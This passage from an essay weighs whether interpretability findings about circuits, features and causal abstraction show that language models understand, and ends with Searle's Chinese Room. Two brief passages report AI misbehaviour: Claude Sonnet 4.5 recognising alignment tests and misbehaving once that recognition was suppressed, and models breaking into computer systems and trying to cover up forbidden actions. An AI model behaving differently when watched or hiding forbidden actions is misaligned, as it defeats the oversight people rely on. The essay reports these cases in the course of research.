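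4. Therefore, it doesn't understand the subject in those cases, and perhaps not at all.

The conclusion that no sound circuitry is at work follows only if C is the model's only sound way to do the task. The many circuits in GPT-2 are a reason to doubt that C is the only sound way, although they may be less separate than they look.

An idle circuit can still be evidence against understanding. As an invented example, suppose a model uses C in 80 per cent of cases, another sound circuit in 10 per cent, and an unsound shortcut in the remaining 10 per cent. Before anyone looks inside, the chance that a given answer comes from sound circuitry is 90 per cent. If C turns out to be idle for that answer, the chance falls to 50 per cent, so it would be a mistake to treat it as zero.

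The heuristic exclusion fallacy starts from the discovery of a cheap rule:

1. A model's answers to a set of problems depend partly on a heuristic, H.
2. H alone would not be a sound way to solve those problems.
3. Therefore, the answers don't come from sound circuitry.
4. Therefore, they don't show understanding.

Finding a heuristic in a language model doesn't rule out sound circuitry, because the heuristic can be part of that circuitry, as it might be in Haiku's method for 36 + 59. With people, it is more reasonable to take a heuristic as evidence against understanding. If a pupil adds whenever a problem contains the word "more", a teacher has good reason to doubt that the pupil understands the problem.

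Researchers can often remove a heuristic to find out whether it is part of a good method or competes with one. If it is a necessary part, accuracy should fall even on ordinary cases. In the film-review model, the heads that responded to actors' names were competing with a better method, since removing them left accuracy on ordinary reviews almost unchanged and greatly improved it on misleading ones.

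### What would count against understanding?

These replies could protect a claim of understanding from almost any evidence against it. If a known circuit is idle, another may be active. If researchers find a heuristic, it may be part of a reliable combination. If the model answers wrongly, unreliable mechanisms may have outweighed the reliable ones.

The claim that a model contains sound circuitry somewhere is nearly impossible to refute, because no one can test every combination of its components. It may also be too easy to confirm. With 32,500 connections to choose from, a search guided by the right answers might assemble a working circuit from parts that the model doesn't normally use as a unit. Queloz and Beckmann guard against this by requiring independent grounds for interpreting a circuit's states and a non-accidental match with the domain. One way to check for an accidental match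 is to choose the components using some cases and test them on quite different ones. Rai and colleagues tested their heads mainly on new numbers in the same template, so their results don't show whether the heads would help as much with parentheses in ordinary code.

A claim about what produced a particular answer is easier to refute, because it predicts the effects of interventions. If a model judges a review by understanding it, its verdict should change when the opinion in the review is reversed, but not when an actor's name is changed. In the film-review model, changing the name often changed the verdict, and Eshuijs and colleagues traced much of this effect to particular components. By Queloz and Beckmann's definition, the model did not understand what it was doing when those components determined its answer.

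To test a claim that a model understands a whole subject, researchers must first specify which cases the claim covers. The claim is doubtful if the model often fails in those cases, its errors follow cues irrelevant to the subject, and neither giving it more room to reason nor amplifying its most reliable components helps. GPT-2 Small is a modest example. It showed no substantial improvement on prompts that needed four closing parentheses, even with 60 of its 144 attention heads amplified. Rai and colleagues could not explain why, since GPT-2 Medium had equally few accurate heads for these prompts but improved to about 100 per cent accuracy.

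This makes it less likely that GPT-2 Small has a sound way to close four parentheses, though some other intervention might still reveal one. If someone insisted that the circuitry must exist whatever any intervention showed, no experiment could support or refute that claim.

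## How far can an account of a circuit be trusted?

An intervention tests a claim about a circuit only if researchers have described the circuit's parts correctly. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed Haiku's Texas features, they relied on a dictionary that a second network had learned, a graph for a single prompt, and their own labels for the features. Any of these could be partly wrong even though the answer changed as expected.

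### Readable features from random networks

A sparse autoencoder is trained to reconstruct activations from few entries, whether or not those entries match the units that the model itself uses. Researchers know of two common kinds of mismatch.

One problem is feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary divides what a smaller one treats as a single feature. Templeton and colleagues found one San Francisco feature in their smallest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet, two in the next and eleven in the largest. The method doesn't show which of these descriptions, if any, is right.

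The other is feature absorption, in which a specific entry replaces a general one on some of the inputs where the general one should be active. Suppose a model marks words that begin with S along one direction and the word "short" along another, at right angles to the first. If the dictionary has an entry for each direction, both are active at strength 1 on "short", and the penalty is proportional to their sum, 2. If the "short" entry instead points halfway between the two directions, it can rebuild the same activation alone at a strength of 1.41. Because this lowers the penalty, the S entry may end up active on every S word except "short", although the model still marks "short" as an S word.

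Both problems affect claims about interactions. If a dictionary has separate entries for "yellow" and "banana", their joint effect on an answer is an interaction between two features, but if it has a single entry for yellow bananas, the same computation looks like the effect of one feature. Any claim that two features interact therefore depends on which dictionary is used.

A more basic worry is that features can be easy to interpret even when the model has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. A language model described each feature from the texts that activated it, then used the description to judge whether marked tokens in other examples had activated the feature.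 For the largest model, these judgements were about as accurate for the random copies as for the trained original. The judgements were close to chance in a control where each token received a new random vector every time it occurred, so not every network passes the test.

Heap and colleagues suggest that the structure may come from the text. Most words are rare, and a network with random weights may largely preserve the differences between them. The random network's features mostly responded to one or a few tokens in every layer, while the trained models' features became less tied to particular tokens in later layers. A feature for the word "bridge" is therefore poor evidence of learning. The Golden Gate Bridge feature is much better evidence, because nothing would lead a random network to respond the same way to a Russian sentence about the bridge and a photograph of it.

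Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested autoencoders on artificial activations built from 3,200 known directions in a space of 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. Each autoencoder also had exactly 3,200 entries. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real text, all four types of autoencoder captured 71 per cent of the variance, which is comparable to the figure of at least 65 per cent for Claude 3 Sonnet. But three of the four recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true directions, nearly all of them common ones, and the best recovered 43 per cent. A good reconstruction therefore doesn't guarantee the right features, though real activations may be easier or harder to decompose into features than these artificial ones.

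They also trained autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B with some parts fixed at random values or kept close to them. These did almost as well as normal ones on the usual tests. They scored 0.87 against 0.90 for how well descriptions fit the features, and 0.73 against 0.72 for making a targeted change to what the model represents. The second result matters more here because a targeted change is an intervention. A dictionary with 73,728 entries for 2,304 dimensions has so many directions that some group of them can probably cover almost any information a researcher wants to change.

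One of these baselines isn't fully random. It let each direction move until its cosine with its random starting point fell to 0.8, and a direction that far from its start can still have a cosine of about 0.6 with a real feature. The experiments therefore show that the usual scores aren't enough to verify what autoencoders find, but they don't show that autoencoders find nothing. In the Dallas example, swapping Texas for California is good evidence that Haiku's internal state contains information about which US state the city is in, and that the answer depends on this information. It is weaker evidence that "Texas" is one of the units in which Haiku computes. The claim that Haiku uses an intermediate step requires only that the information is present and that the answer depends on it.

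### What an attribution graph leaves out

The part of an activation that a dictionary misses may be important. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimates how much worse a language model predicts text when an autoencoder's reconstruction replaces the residual stream at one layer. With the best autoencoders of the time, the model usually did no better than one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. Neel Nanda replied that the conversion to compute is hard to do well. But a circuit runs through many layers, and replacing the activations at several of them at once could do more damage.

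When the cross-layer transcoders that Ameisen and colleagues introduced in 2025 replaced all of the original model's MLP layers, they reproduced its top prediction in only about half of cases. An attribution graph corrects this mismatch on the chosen prompt by adding error nodes, which supply the missing amounts without explaining them. As an invented example, suppose a feature that promotes "Austin" has a threshold of 1 and receives 0.6 from Texas features and 0.5 from error nodes. Suppressing the Texas features switches it off, which confirms that they matter. But the 0.5 from error nodes could come from a shortcut through Dallas, more information about Texas, or something no one has thought of.

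Because each graph covers only one prompt, a claim about how Haiku finds capitals in general needs many graphs, or interventions on many prompts.

The published graphs aren't a random sample either. Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they say that even those accounts cover a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. If tidy mechanisms are easier to trace, the successes will make the model look tidier than it is. Suppose, again with invented figures, that Haiku uses a tidy mechanism on 30 per cent of prompts, and that the method succeeds on 70 per cent of those but only 6 per cent of the rest. The method would succeed on about a quarter of all prompts, and five out of six successes would show a tidy mechanism. This is why the graphs are better evidence that a model can work in a certain way than that it usually does.

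### Two circuits for the same four answers

Even a graph with no errors might be one of several correct accounts. Consider a network that has to say whether exactly one of two inputs, a and b, is 1. It has four neurons:

p = ReLU(a + b), q = ReLU(a + b − 1), r = ReLU(a − b), s = ReLU(b − a).

The network adds p − 2q to r + s and answers "yes" if the total is above 0.5.

| a | b | p | q | p − 2q | r | s | r + s | Answer |
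|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |

Either pair of neurons alone gives every answer correctly. The first pair computes "at least one, but not both", and the second computes "a without b, or b without a". A researcher who found only one pair would have a circuit that passes the test of sufficiency but an incomplete account of the network.

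A single neuron can also have several interpretations. The values of p fit "at least one input is 1", but they also fit "the number of inputs that are 1". An intervention can rule out some interpretations. If the network answered "yes" only when p was odd, copying p = 2 from the last row into the second would change the answer to "no", but the answer stays "yes". However, p could still be a count that the network subtracts from when both inputs are 1.

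In 2025, Maxime Méloux and colleagues studied networks of this kind, which are small enough that researchers can list every candidate explanation. They found that many circuits could reproduce a network's behaviour and that one circuit could have many interpretations. When they started from algorithms instead, they found that several could fit the same network, and that a single algorithm could fit it in several places. The many sufficient circuits in GPT-2 suggest that larger models have the same problem.

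Whether this matters for understanding depends on how the candidate accounts differ. Both pairs of neurons in the example are sound ways to do the task, so a claim of sound circuitry holds whichever pair a researcher finds. The claim is in doubt when one account describes a sound method, another describes a shortcut, and both fit all the data. With only four possible inputs, there are no further cases that could separate them, but with language there are nearly always more to try. An account that predicts the results of new interventions then has an advantage over one that only fits the old results. Méloux and colleagues raise the possibility that an explanation needn't be unique if it allows people to predict and control the network.

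### Matching any algorithm to any network

In many of the experiments on months, programs and Othello, researchers started with a hypothesis about what the network represents and then looked for that representation inside it. The formal version of this approach is called causal abstraction. An algorithm is an abstraction of a network if some map translates the network's states into the algorithm's variables, such that changing a variable has the same effect as making the corresponding change in the network.

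For "six months after August", the variables could be the starting month m and the number of steps n. A reversible map τ splits a state h into a part for each variable and a remainder:

τ(h) = (m, n, rest).

To swap August for April, the researcher changes only the month and converts the result back:

h′ = τ⁻¹(April, six, rest).

If the network continues from h′ and outputs "October", the swap has worked. The share of swaps that work measures how well the algorithm fits the network.

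The definition sets no limit on how complicated τ can be. In 2025, Denis Sutter and colleagues proved that without such a limit, any network can be matched to any algorithm under fairly mild assumptions. The main idea relies on two of them. The first is that different questions produce different states, so τ can recover the whole question from a state and compute the variables itself. The second is that the network can produce every answer from some state at that layer. After a swap, τ⁻¹ can then compute the answer the algorithm would give and return a state from which the network produces it. Every swap succeeds, even if the network never combined a month with a number of steps.

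In that case the map does the task, much like Ned Block's lookup machine, and the network only supplies labels for the questions and answers. Sutter and colleagues showed this with language models that had random weights. Their maps scored perfectly at completing "John gave a drink to", a task such models can't do at all.

One remedy is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations, which have much less room to store a table of answers. Most experiments do this, including the search for months and sums in Llama 3.1 8B. The restriction is reasonable because the next layer also begins by multiplying the state by matrices, so it can easily use information in linear form. But it assumes that models encode what matters linearly, and they may not. In Othello-GPT, linear probes for black and white discs did badly because the network had recorded discs as "mine" and "theirs" instead of by colour.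 A researcher who relied only on those probes would have missed the board. Allowing any powerful probe would not have solved the problem, because such a probe could find a board in almost anything.

Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complex a map may be. Testing the map on new cases helps, because a map that had only memorised answers would fail. But a powerful enough map could learn to add months from its training examples and pass these tests without any help from the network. Researchers can check for this by fitting the same kind of map to a network with random weights. If it does equally well there, its success on the trained network isn't evidence of what that network learned.

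The best evidence comes from using the map in ways it was not fitted for. For example, transferring the state from 6 + 8 into a question about months tended to make Llama answer "February". If the map had only listed which states lead to which months, there would have been no reason to expect it to work with a state from a sum.

### Were the neurons readable all along?

Researchers built dictionaries of features because they thought superposition made neurons unreadable. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this was largely a mistake. He and Chris Olah had found the circuit that introduced the idea of superposition in 2019.

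That circuit was in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, where a feature for cars seemed to spread into several neurons for dogs. Cammarata and Olah thought the network was storing the car there for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination. He also blames the confusing neurons in the network's last layer on its architecture. In a version with ordinary improvements but the same size and training data, he found at least 99 per cent of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. Smaller versions used broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, rather than packing unrelated things together.

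Cammarata's main figures for language models come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, which counted the two ends of each neuron's range separately. About 90 per cent of these ends had one main job, about 7 per cent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent were not yet understood. By contrast, a project he started at OpenAI in 2023 had rated about 1.7 per cent of neurons as interpretable by its most generous measure. He thinks most of the remaining oddities arise when a neuron extends its job step by step. For example, one neuron detected "iy", then "diy" and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

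He warns that the percentages depend on how weak an activation must be to be ignored, and on what counts as one job. The second choice is more worrying because people are good at finding connections after the fact. One could test this by showing judges one set of jobs from a single neuron and another drawn at random from different neurons, without saying which is which, and asking how closely the jobs in each set are related.

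*Media Monitor* (2026) summarises objections from MIT Technology Review's coverage. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch and said that it doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01 per cent of how the best models work, and objected that the essay misleads the public about the state of the field. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, found the work interesting but thought it didn't change the overall picture much.

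Potts's first complaint is now somewhat weaker. In November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), including Cammarata, published detailed measurements on another Qwen model in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. When they removed the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9 per cent. Using descriptions written by AI agents, a judge model distinguished passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. This is an easy test, since even a description as crude as "American states" would do well for a neuron about Colorado. A harder test used the descriptions to simulate a neuron's strong activations token by token, which reversed 73 per cent of the restorable damage from switching the neuron off. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons have several unrelated functions. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*,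 testingthewaters (2026) points out that no one outside the leading companies knows whether the methods work on those companies' unpublished architectures, but expects that at least some of the methods do.

Hilton's objection and Cammarata's figures are compatible, because describing a neuron is much easier than explaining what thousands of neurons do together. In Llama's arithmetic, for example, a researcher could correctly label a neuron that responds when a sum is one more than a multiple of 5, and classify it as a heuristic. Feucht and colleagues had to study how the 28 neurons combine to find that they perform addition. Cammarata also considers it an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

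If he is right, claims about structured meaning are better supported. Researchers could measure interactions between the network's own units, without a second network that introduces splitting, absorption or reconstruction errors. Some already do, as in the study that traced the route from a city to its state through individual neurons of Llama 3.1 8B. What a neuron groups together would also be evidence about what the model treats as related. But as with the frog that snaps at flies and bees, it would still be unclear what a neuron with several related functions represents. The neuron that responds to "diy" and "do it yourself" might represent the idea of doing things oneself, or only a list of phrases.

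If superposition is common, the model's units are hidden and every dictionary is a guess at them. Some apparent interactions would then be interference, as when two features in a space with too few dimensions activate a third that is absent. Such an interaction could change an answer without having any meaning. Researchers would have to show, case by case, that an interaction reflects the subject matter and that the model benefits from it. The evidence that models represent who did what to whom would hold whether or not superposition is common, because the formula that McCoy and colleagues substituted for a model's states doesn't depend on single neurons, or the entries of any dictionary, being meaningful.

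### From small networks to large ones

The most complete accounts of circuits come from small networks, such as the one-layer transformer that adds numbers by treating them as positions on a circle. Researchers know its whole algorithm and can say what happens when they remove each part. No one has such a complete account of a large language model, where even the best accounts cover only one step of one kind of task.

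*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 post from Google DeepMind, explains that the company's interpretability team had stopped aiming to reverse-engineer whole networks because it was disappointed with its own and others' progress. The post cites superposition, especially when a feature is spread over several layers, and the persistent errors of dictionaries. Self-repair is another obstacle, because backup components like those in GPT-2 can hide what a removed part did. Newer models also write out long chains of reasoning, use tools and act over many turns, so the computation behind an answer no longer fits into one pass through the network.

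The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. It expected classifiers built on their features to handle unfamiliar data better than ordinary probes, but this mostly turned out to be false. It still considers autoencoders useful for discovering things no one thought to look for. When researchers already know what they want to study, it recommends building a dataset for that purpose instead.

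The post's main example of a better approach involves Claude Sonnet 4.5, which seemed never to misbehave in Anthropic's alignment tests but had become good at recognising tests. When researchers at Anthropic subtracted a direction associated with this recognition, the rate of misbehaviour rose from 0 to about 8 per cent. They had found the best direction by comparing a single pair of prompts, without a detailed account of the circuit. This shows that people can control a model without fully understanding it, but it is weak evidence about how the model works, because many different mechanisms could produce the same change in behaviour.

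*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* also advises against starting exploratory work with toy models or language models as small as GPT-2 Small, because researchers can end up studying "weird quirks that will not generalise". The finding that Llama adds months with the neurons it uses for ordinary sums supports this advice, since extrapolating from the one-layer network would have wrongly predicted that Llama turns around a circle of twelve months. The more general finding that networks can add by combining waves with different periods did carry over.

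Anthropic has moved in the same direction. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that the company's team had long aimed to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks by breaking them into readable parts and describing how the parts interact. Over the previous year, the team had turned towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards descriptions of what models do at other levels of detail. Lindsey gives urgency as a reason. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so what a model writes may reveal less about how it reached an answer. Models have also broken into real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and the company needs to find out why.

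These decisions are mainly about where research will be most useful, so they are limited evidence about whether a complete account is possible. Google DeepMind says it can't rule out that the more ambitious goal would be reached with enough time and investment. One reader of its post objected that people who make important scientific discoveries can seldom say in advance what the discoveries will be good for.

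For now, claims about large models have to rest on partial accounts, which are much better at showing that a model can use one route than that it uses no others. Researchers need to find only one working route and intervene on it to show that Haiku can use Texas as a step towards Austin. But to show that a model has only shortcuts for a task, or that only a general rule produces its answers, they would need to rule out every other route, including any through the error nodes.

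## Could a complete account of the circuits still leave the question open?

Some philosophers think that even a correct description of every circuit in a large language model would not show that the model understands anything. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the field as still deeply divided on this question and traces the classic sceptical argument to John Searle's Chinese Room.

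### A story about a hamburger

Searle's target in 1980 was a program by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one such story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burnt, and he storms out of the restaurant without paying. Asked whether he ate it, people say no, although the story doesn't mention it. Schank's program could do the same because it contained general information about restaurants. Searle used "strong AI" to mean the view that such a machine literally understands the story and that its program explains how people understand stories. He had no objection to using computers as tools for studying the mind.

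To test this view, he imagines doing the program's work himself. Someone has locked him in a room and given him three batches of Chinese writing, which he can't read, with rules in English for matching the characters by their shapes. He doesn't know that the batches are information about restaurants, a story, and questions about the story, or that the characters he hands back are answers. Eventually, his answers are as good as a native speaker's. He also answers questions about stories in English. His answers in the two languages look equally good from outside, but he understands only the English stories.

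The paper's argument consists of five propositions:

1. Certain brain processes are enough to produce intentionality, the property of being about something, as a belief can be about the weather.
2. Running a computer program is never enough by itself to produce intentionality.
3. Therefore, the brain doesn't produce intentionality by running a program.
4. Anything that produces intentionality must have causal powers equal to the brain's.
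5. Therefore, nobody could create intentionality artificially just by designing programs. They would have to duplicate the brain's causal powers.

Searle takes the first proposition to be an empirical fact, and the third follows from the first two. He calls the fourth a trivial consequence of the first, which is true only if "equal" means equal in the power to produce intentionality. The fifth follows from the second and fourth. Nearly everything therefore depends on the second. Searle argues for it with the Chinese room, where he runs the program without understanding Chinese. He explains that programs have "only a syntax but no semantics" because they handle symbols by their shapes, and a symbol's shape doesn't determine its meaning.

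The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes Searle as trying to show that digital computers cannot understand language or think. Searle's own conclusion is narrower, since he denies only that running the right program is enough for understanding. He says that digital computers can think, because people can think and a human brain can be described as running many programs.

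### Memorising the rule book

According to the systems reply, the man in the room doesn't understand Chinese, but the whole system, which includes him, the rules, the scratch paper and the stores of symbols, does. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and do every calculation in his head, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Searle concludes that the system wouldn't understand it either, "because the system is just a part of him".

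That inference isn't safe, because part of a person can do things that the person can't. The visual system works out distances from small differences between the images in the two eyes, even in people who know no trigonometry. Searle considers a version of this objection in which the man has one subsystem for English and another for Chinese. He replies that the English subsystem knows the stories are about restaurants, while the Chinese one knows only that "squoggle squoggle" comes after "squiggle squiggle". He also asks what grounds there are for saying that the Chinese subsystem understands, apart from its good answers and the program that produces them. If those were enough, he argues, we would have to say that the stomach understands too, since at some level of description it also processes information.

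### What circuit findings change

Circuit findings help the systems reply. They rule out Ned Block's lookup table as a description of real models and make Searle's description of the Chinese subsystem look too crude. When Haiku answers the question about Dallas, for example, it relies on an internal state for Texas, and nothing in a stomach corresponds to Texas in this way. This gives a defender of the systems reply independent grounds for treating a model differently from a stomach.

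But Searle's second proposition applies to every program. Suppose that the man in the room works through Llama 3.1 8B by hand to answer a question in Chinese about the month six months after August. Each token takes roughly 16 billion multiplications and additions, or about 500 years at one per second. At some point he calculates the activations of the 28 neurons that add 8 and 6, but he doesn't know that he is adding 8 and 6, or that the numbers have anything to do with months. A researcher could tell him what the neurons do, but he still wouldn't understand the Chinese question. Circuit findings show what kind of rules he is following, but Searle claims that following rules of any kind isn't enough for understanding.

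The 500 years are also a reason to be less confident in the example. We have no experience with processes as large as a good program would need, so our intuitions about them may be unreliable. Picturing a man shuffling cards instead makes it easy to feel sure that nothing understands Chinese.

The brain simulator reply comes closest to a complete account of the circuits. It describes a program that reproduces every neuron firing in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle responds by replacing the program with a man who opens and closes valves in a set of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse. The system produces the right answers, but Searle thinks it absurd to say that the man and the pipes together understand Chinese. In his view, the simulation copies the pattern of firings without the causal properties that produce understanding, just as simulating a rainstorm doesn't make anyone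 wet. If he is right, even a complete wiring diagram of a person's brain would not by itself show that the person understands anything.

However, Searle's comparison to a simulated rainstorm, which doesn't get anything wet, assumes what he needs to prove. A simulated calculator gives real answers, and the two sides disagree about whether understanding is more like rain or like calculation.

A defender of language models can also accept the second proposition. Coelho Mollo and Millière defend a theory on which a state means something partly because training selected it for tracking the world. Two systems could then run the same program, and only the one with the right history would have states with meaning. The program alone would not be enough, as Searle says, but a trained model also has a training history. Searle would probably answer as he does when someone proposes connecting the computer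 to a robot's camera and limbs. He puts the man inside the robot, where some of the Chinese symbols now come from the camera, and points out that the man still doesn't know what any of them mean. This again treats the man's ignorance as proof that the larger system is ignorant, which defenders of the systems reply deny.

### Does understanding require experience?

Someone could accept that a model's states are about the world and still deny that the model understands, because they think understanding requires conscious experience. This objection differs from Searle's, which concerns what symbols mean.

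Millière and Buckner report an emerging consensus among philosophers and cognitive scientists that current language models are unlikely to be conscious. Some are biological naturalists, who think consciousness depends on detailed properties of living bodies, in which information processing is closely tied to metabolism and survival. Others think a machine could be conscious but that transformers lack features required by leading theories, such as feedback loops and a "global workspace" that integrates information from different parts of the system. In a survey of American adults, however, 67 per cent attributed at least some consciousness to ChatGPT.

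A complete account of the circuits could show whether a model has a global workspace. Anthropic's July 2026 paper on the J-space already argues that language models have one. But concluding that a model has experiences requires the further premise that any system with such a workspace is conscious, which studying the circuits can't establish. A biological naturalist could accept the whole account and still deny that the model is conscious, because it has no metabolism. Scientists studying people can compare brain activity with what people say they experience. A model's reports about itself are much weaker evidence, because it has learned from human writing how people describe their experiences.

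It is also unclear whether understanding requires experience. A doctor who is fast asleep still understands preeclampsia, although she isn't consciously thinking about it. One could reply that she understands it only because she could wake up and consciously think about it, but then we need to know what conscious thought adds. If a model could draw the same conclusions as the doctor, explain them and correct its mistakes, all without experience, it would be hard to say what it had failed to understand about the disease. It might still not know what a headache feels like, but that matters much less for understanding why the disease affects vision than for understanding pain.

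### Is the mathematics enough?

Deflationists, in Queloz and Beckmann's sense of the term, think mathematical or statistical language describes these models best and that we should stop using words like "understanding" for them. In one sense, we already have a complete mathematical description of any model with published weights, since anyone with enough computing power can calculate everything it does.

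Queloz and Beckmann answer with what they call the reintroduction argument. A doctor has to decide whether to trust a model's diagnosis. The mathematical description fits an excellent diagnosis and a ludicrous one equally well, so it doesn't help her. She can't tell from benchmark scores whether the model relies on shortcuts, because it could score 95 per cent either way. Nor can she go by how often the model has been right about similar patients, because which patients count as similar depends on what is causing this patient's illness, which is what she consulted the model to find out.

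The doctor therefore has to ask whether the process that produced the answer responds to what makes a difference to the disease, whether it would still work if irrelevant details changed, and whether the diagnosis fits with what the model says about treatment. These questions correspond to the main philosophical accounts of understanding. She may prefer to speak of "structure-tracking pattern-matching", but Queloz and Beckmann think this brings back the concept of understanding, or a close descendant, under another name.

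This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the mathematics makes every other description unnecessary. A list of the position of every molecule in a car would also be complete in a sense, but a mechanic couldn't use it to tell whether the brakes were safe.

The argument doesn't show that any model understands. Hospitals need to tell which drugs work, but that need isn't evidence that a particular drug does. Queloz and Beckmann don't claim that the argument shows this. On their account, the evidence has to come from finding sound circuitry and showing that it controls the answer.

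It is more doubtful whether the concept the doctor needs is understanding. A nurse deciding whether to trust a thermometer faces simple versions of the doctor's questions. She needs to know whether the reading would change if the patient's temperature did, and whether the mechanism works over the whole range. The thermometer's track record could mislead her, because a broken one that always shows 37 degrees would be right about most healthy people. But no one thinks that a working thermometer understands fever. Searle makes a similar point about automatic doors. We say that a door "knows" when to open, but he regards this as a metaphor that reflects our own purposes.

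Queloz and Beckmann could reply that the doctor asks about much more than one quantity. She wants to know whether the model has connected causes, symptoms and treatments correctly and can use those connections in a new case. This is a real difference, and understanding may well consist in having enough of this structure. But the reintroduction argument requires only that a substitute concept serve some of the purposes of the concept of understanding, and the nurse's concept of a good thermometer does that too. So the argument shows that we need a concept of reliability that depends on how a system works as well as on its past results. Calling this "understanding" requires the further premise that understanding consists in such a match between mechanism and subject, which Searle rejects.

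The choice of word affects what people infer. If a human doctor understands a disease, we expect her to be able to explain her diagnosis and spot mistakes in a colleague's. Queloz and Beckmann warn against expecting the same of current models, because separate circuits may produce these abilities. Understanding in their sense therefore implies less about a model than ordinary understanding implies about a doctor, and a deflationist could reasonably prefer a word that doesn't lead people to assume the other abilities.

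### Judging people and judging models

According to the other minds reply to Searle, we know from people's behaviour alone that they understand, without inspecting their neurons, so we should judge computers the same way. Searle answers that he is asking what we attribute to people when we say that they understand, not how we know that they do.

Searle says we attribute mental states to dogs because we can't otherwise make sense of their behaviour and because they are made of similar stuff to us. He would also attribute them to a robot that behaved like a person, until he learned that a formal program produced its behaviour. For him, then, a complete account of a model's circuits would weaken the case for understanding, however impressive the circuits were. He allows that Martians with brains made of something else might have intentionality and calls this an empirical question, but he describes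 no experiment that would answer it.

Looking inside people wouldn't remove all doubt either. In *AI interpretability has the same problems as philosophy of mind*, Goedecke imagines a mind-reader who knows German and examines the brain of someone who doesn't. By combining the person's responses to particular letters, the mind-reader could find a pattern that occurs whenever the person sees a German verb, even though the person can't recognise one. Researchers who study models face the same problem when a probe is too powerful. Few people think such puzzles are a reason to stop attributing beliefs to one another.

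There is still good reason to demand more evidence about models, because we know from long experience that people who can explain a procedure can usually carry it out, and we have no comparable experience with models. Even with people, the assumption sometimes fails. Queloz and Beckmann cite research in which people who felt sure they understood a familiar mechanism found large gaps in their understanding when they had to explain it. Beckmann and Queloz point out that people also rely on shortcuts but can override them and look for a few principles that explain many facts. Studying circuits is one way to find out how far a model does something similar.

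The opposite mistake is to demand that models succeed in the way people do. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) describe two forms of this mistake, one of which is to treat every failure as proof that a model lacks an ability, without checking whether something else caused the failure. In one study, people did better than language models at making verbs agree with their subjects in sentences with nested clauses, but only the people had received instructions, practice and feedback. When Andrew Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better.

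The other form, which Millière and Rathkopf call mechanistic chauvinism, is to assume that a model lacks real competence whenever its method differs from ours. They argue that a method should be judged by how general and flexible it is. By that standard, Llama's method of addition counts in its favour to the extent that it generalises, even though people aren't taught to add using circles. They recommend that researchers start by looking for human abilities in models, and revise these categories as they learn how the models work.

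Millière and Rathkopf also propose leaving physical implementation out of the definition of an ability. If the definition of understanding required neurons, no model on a silicon chip could have it, and there would be nothing to test. Their rule is sensible for studying what models can do, but it doesn't refute Searle, who thinks that the material may matter and that whether it does is an empirical question. But he doesn't identify the causal powers that brains have and computers lack, so his argument gives researchers nothing to look for. It also treats all programs alike, so it can't help the doctor choose between two models.
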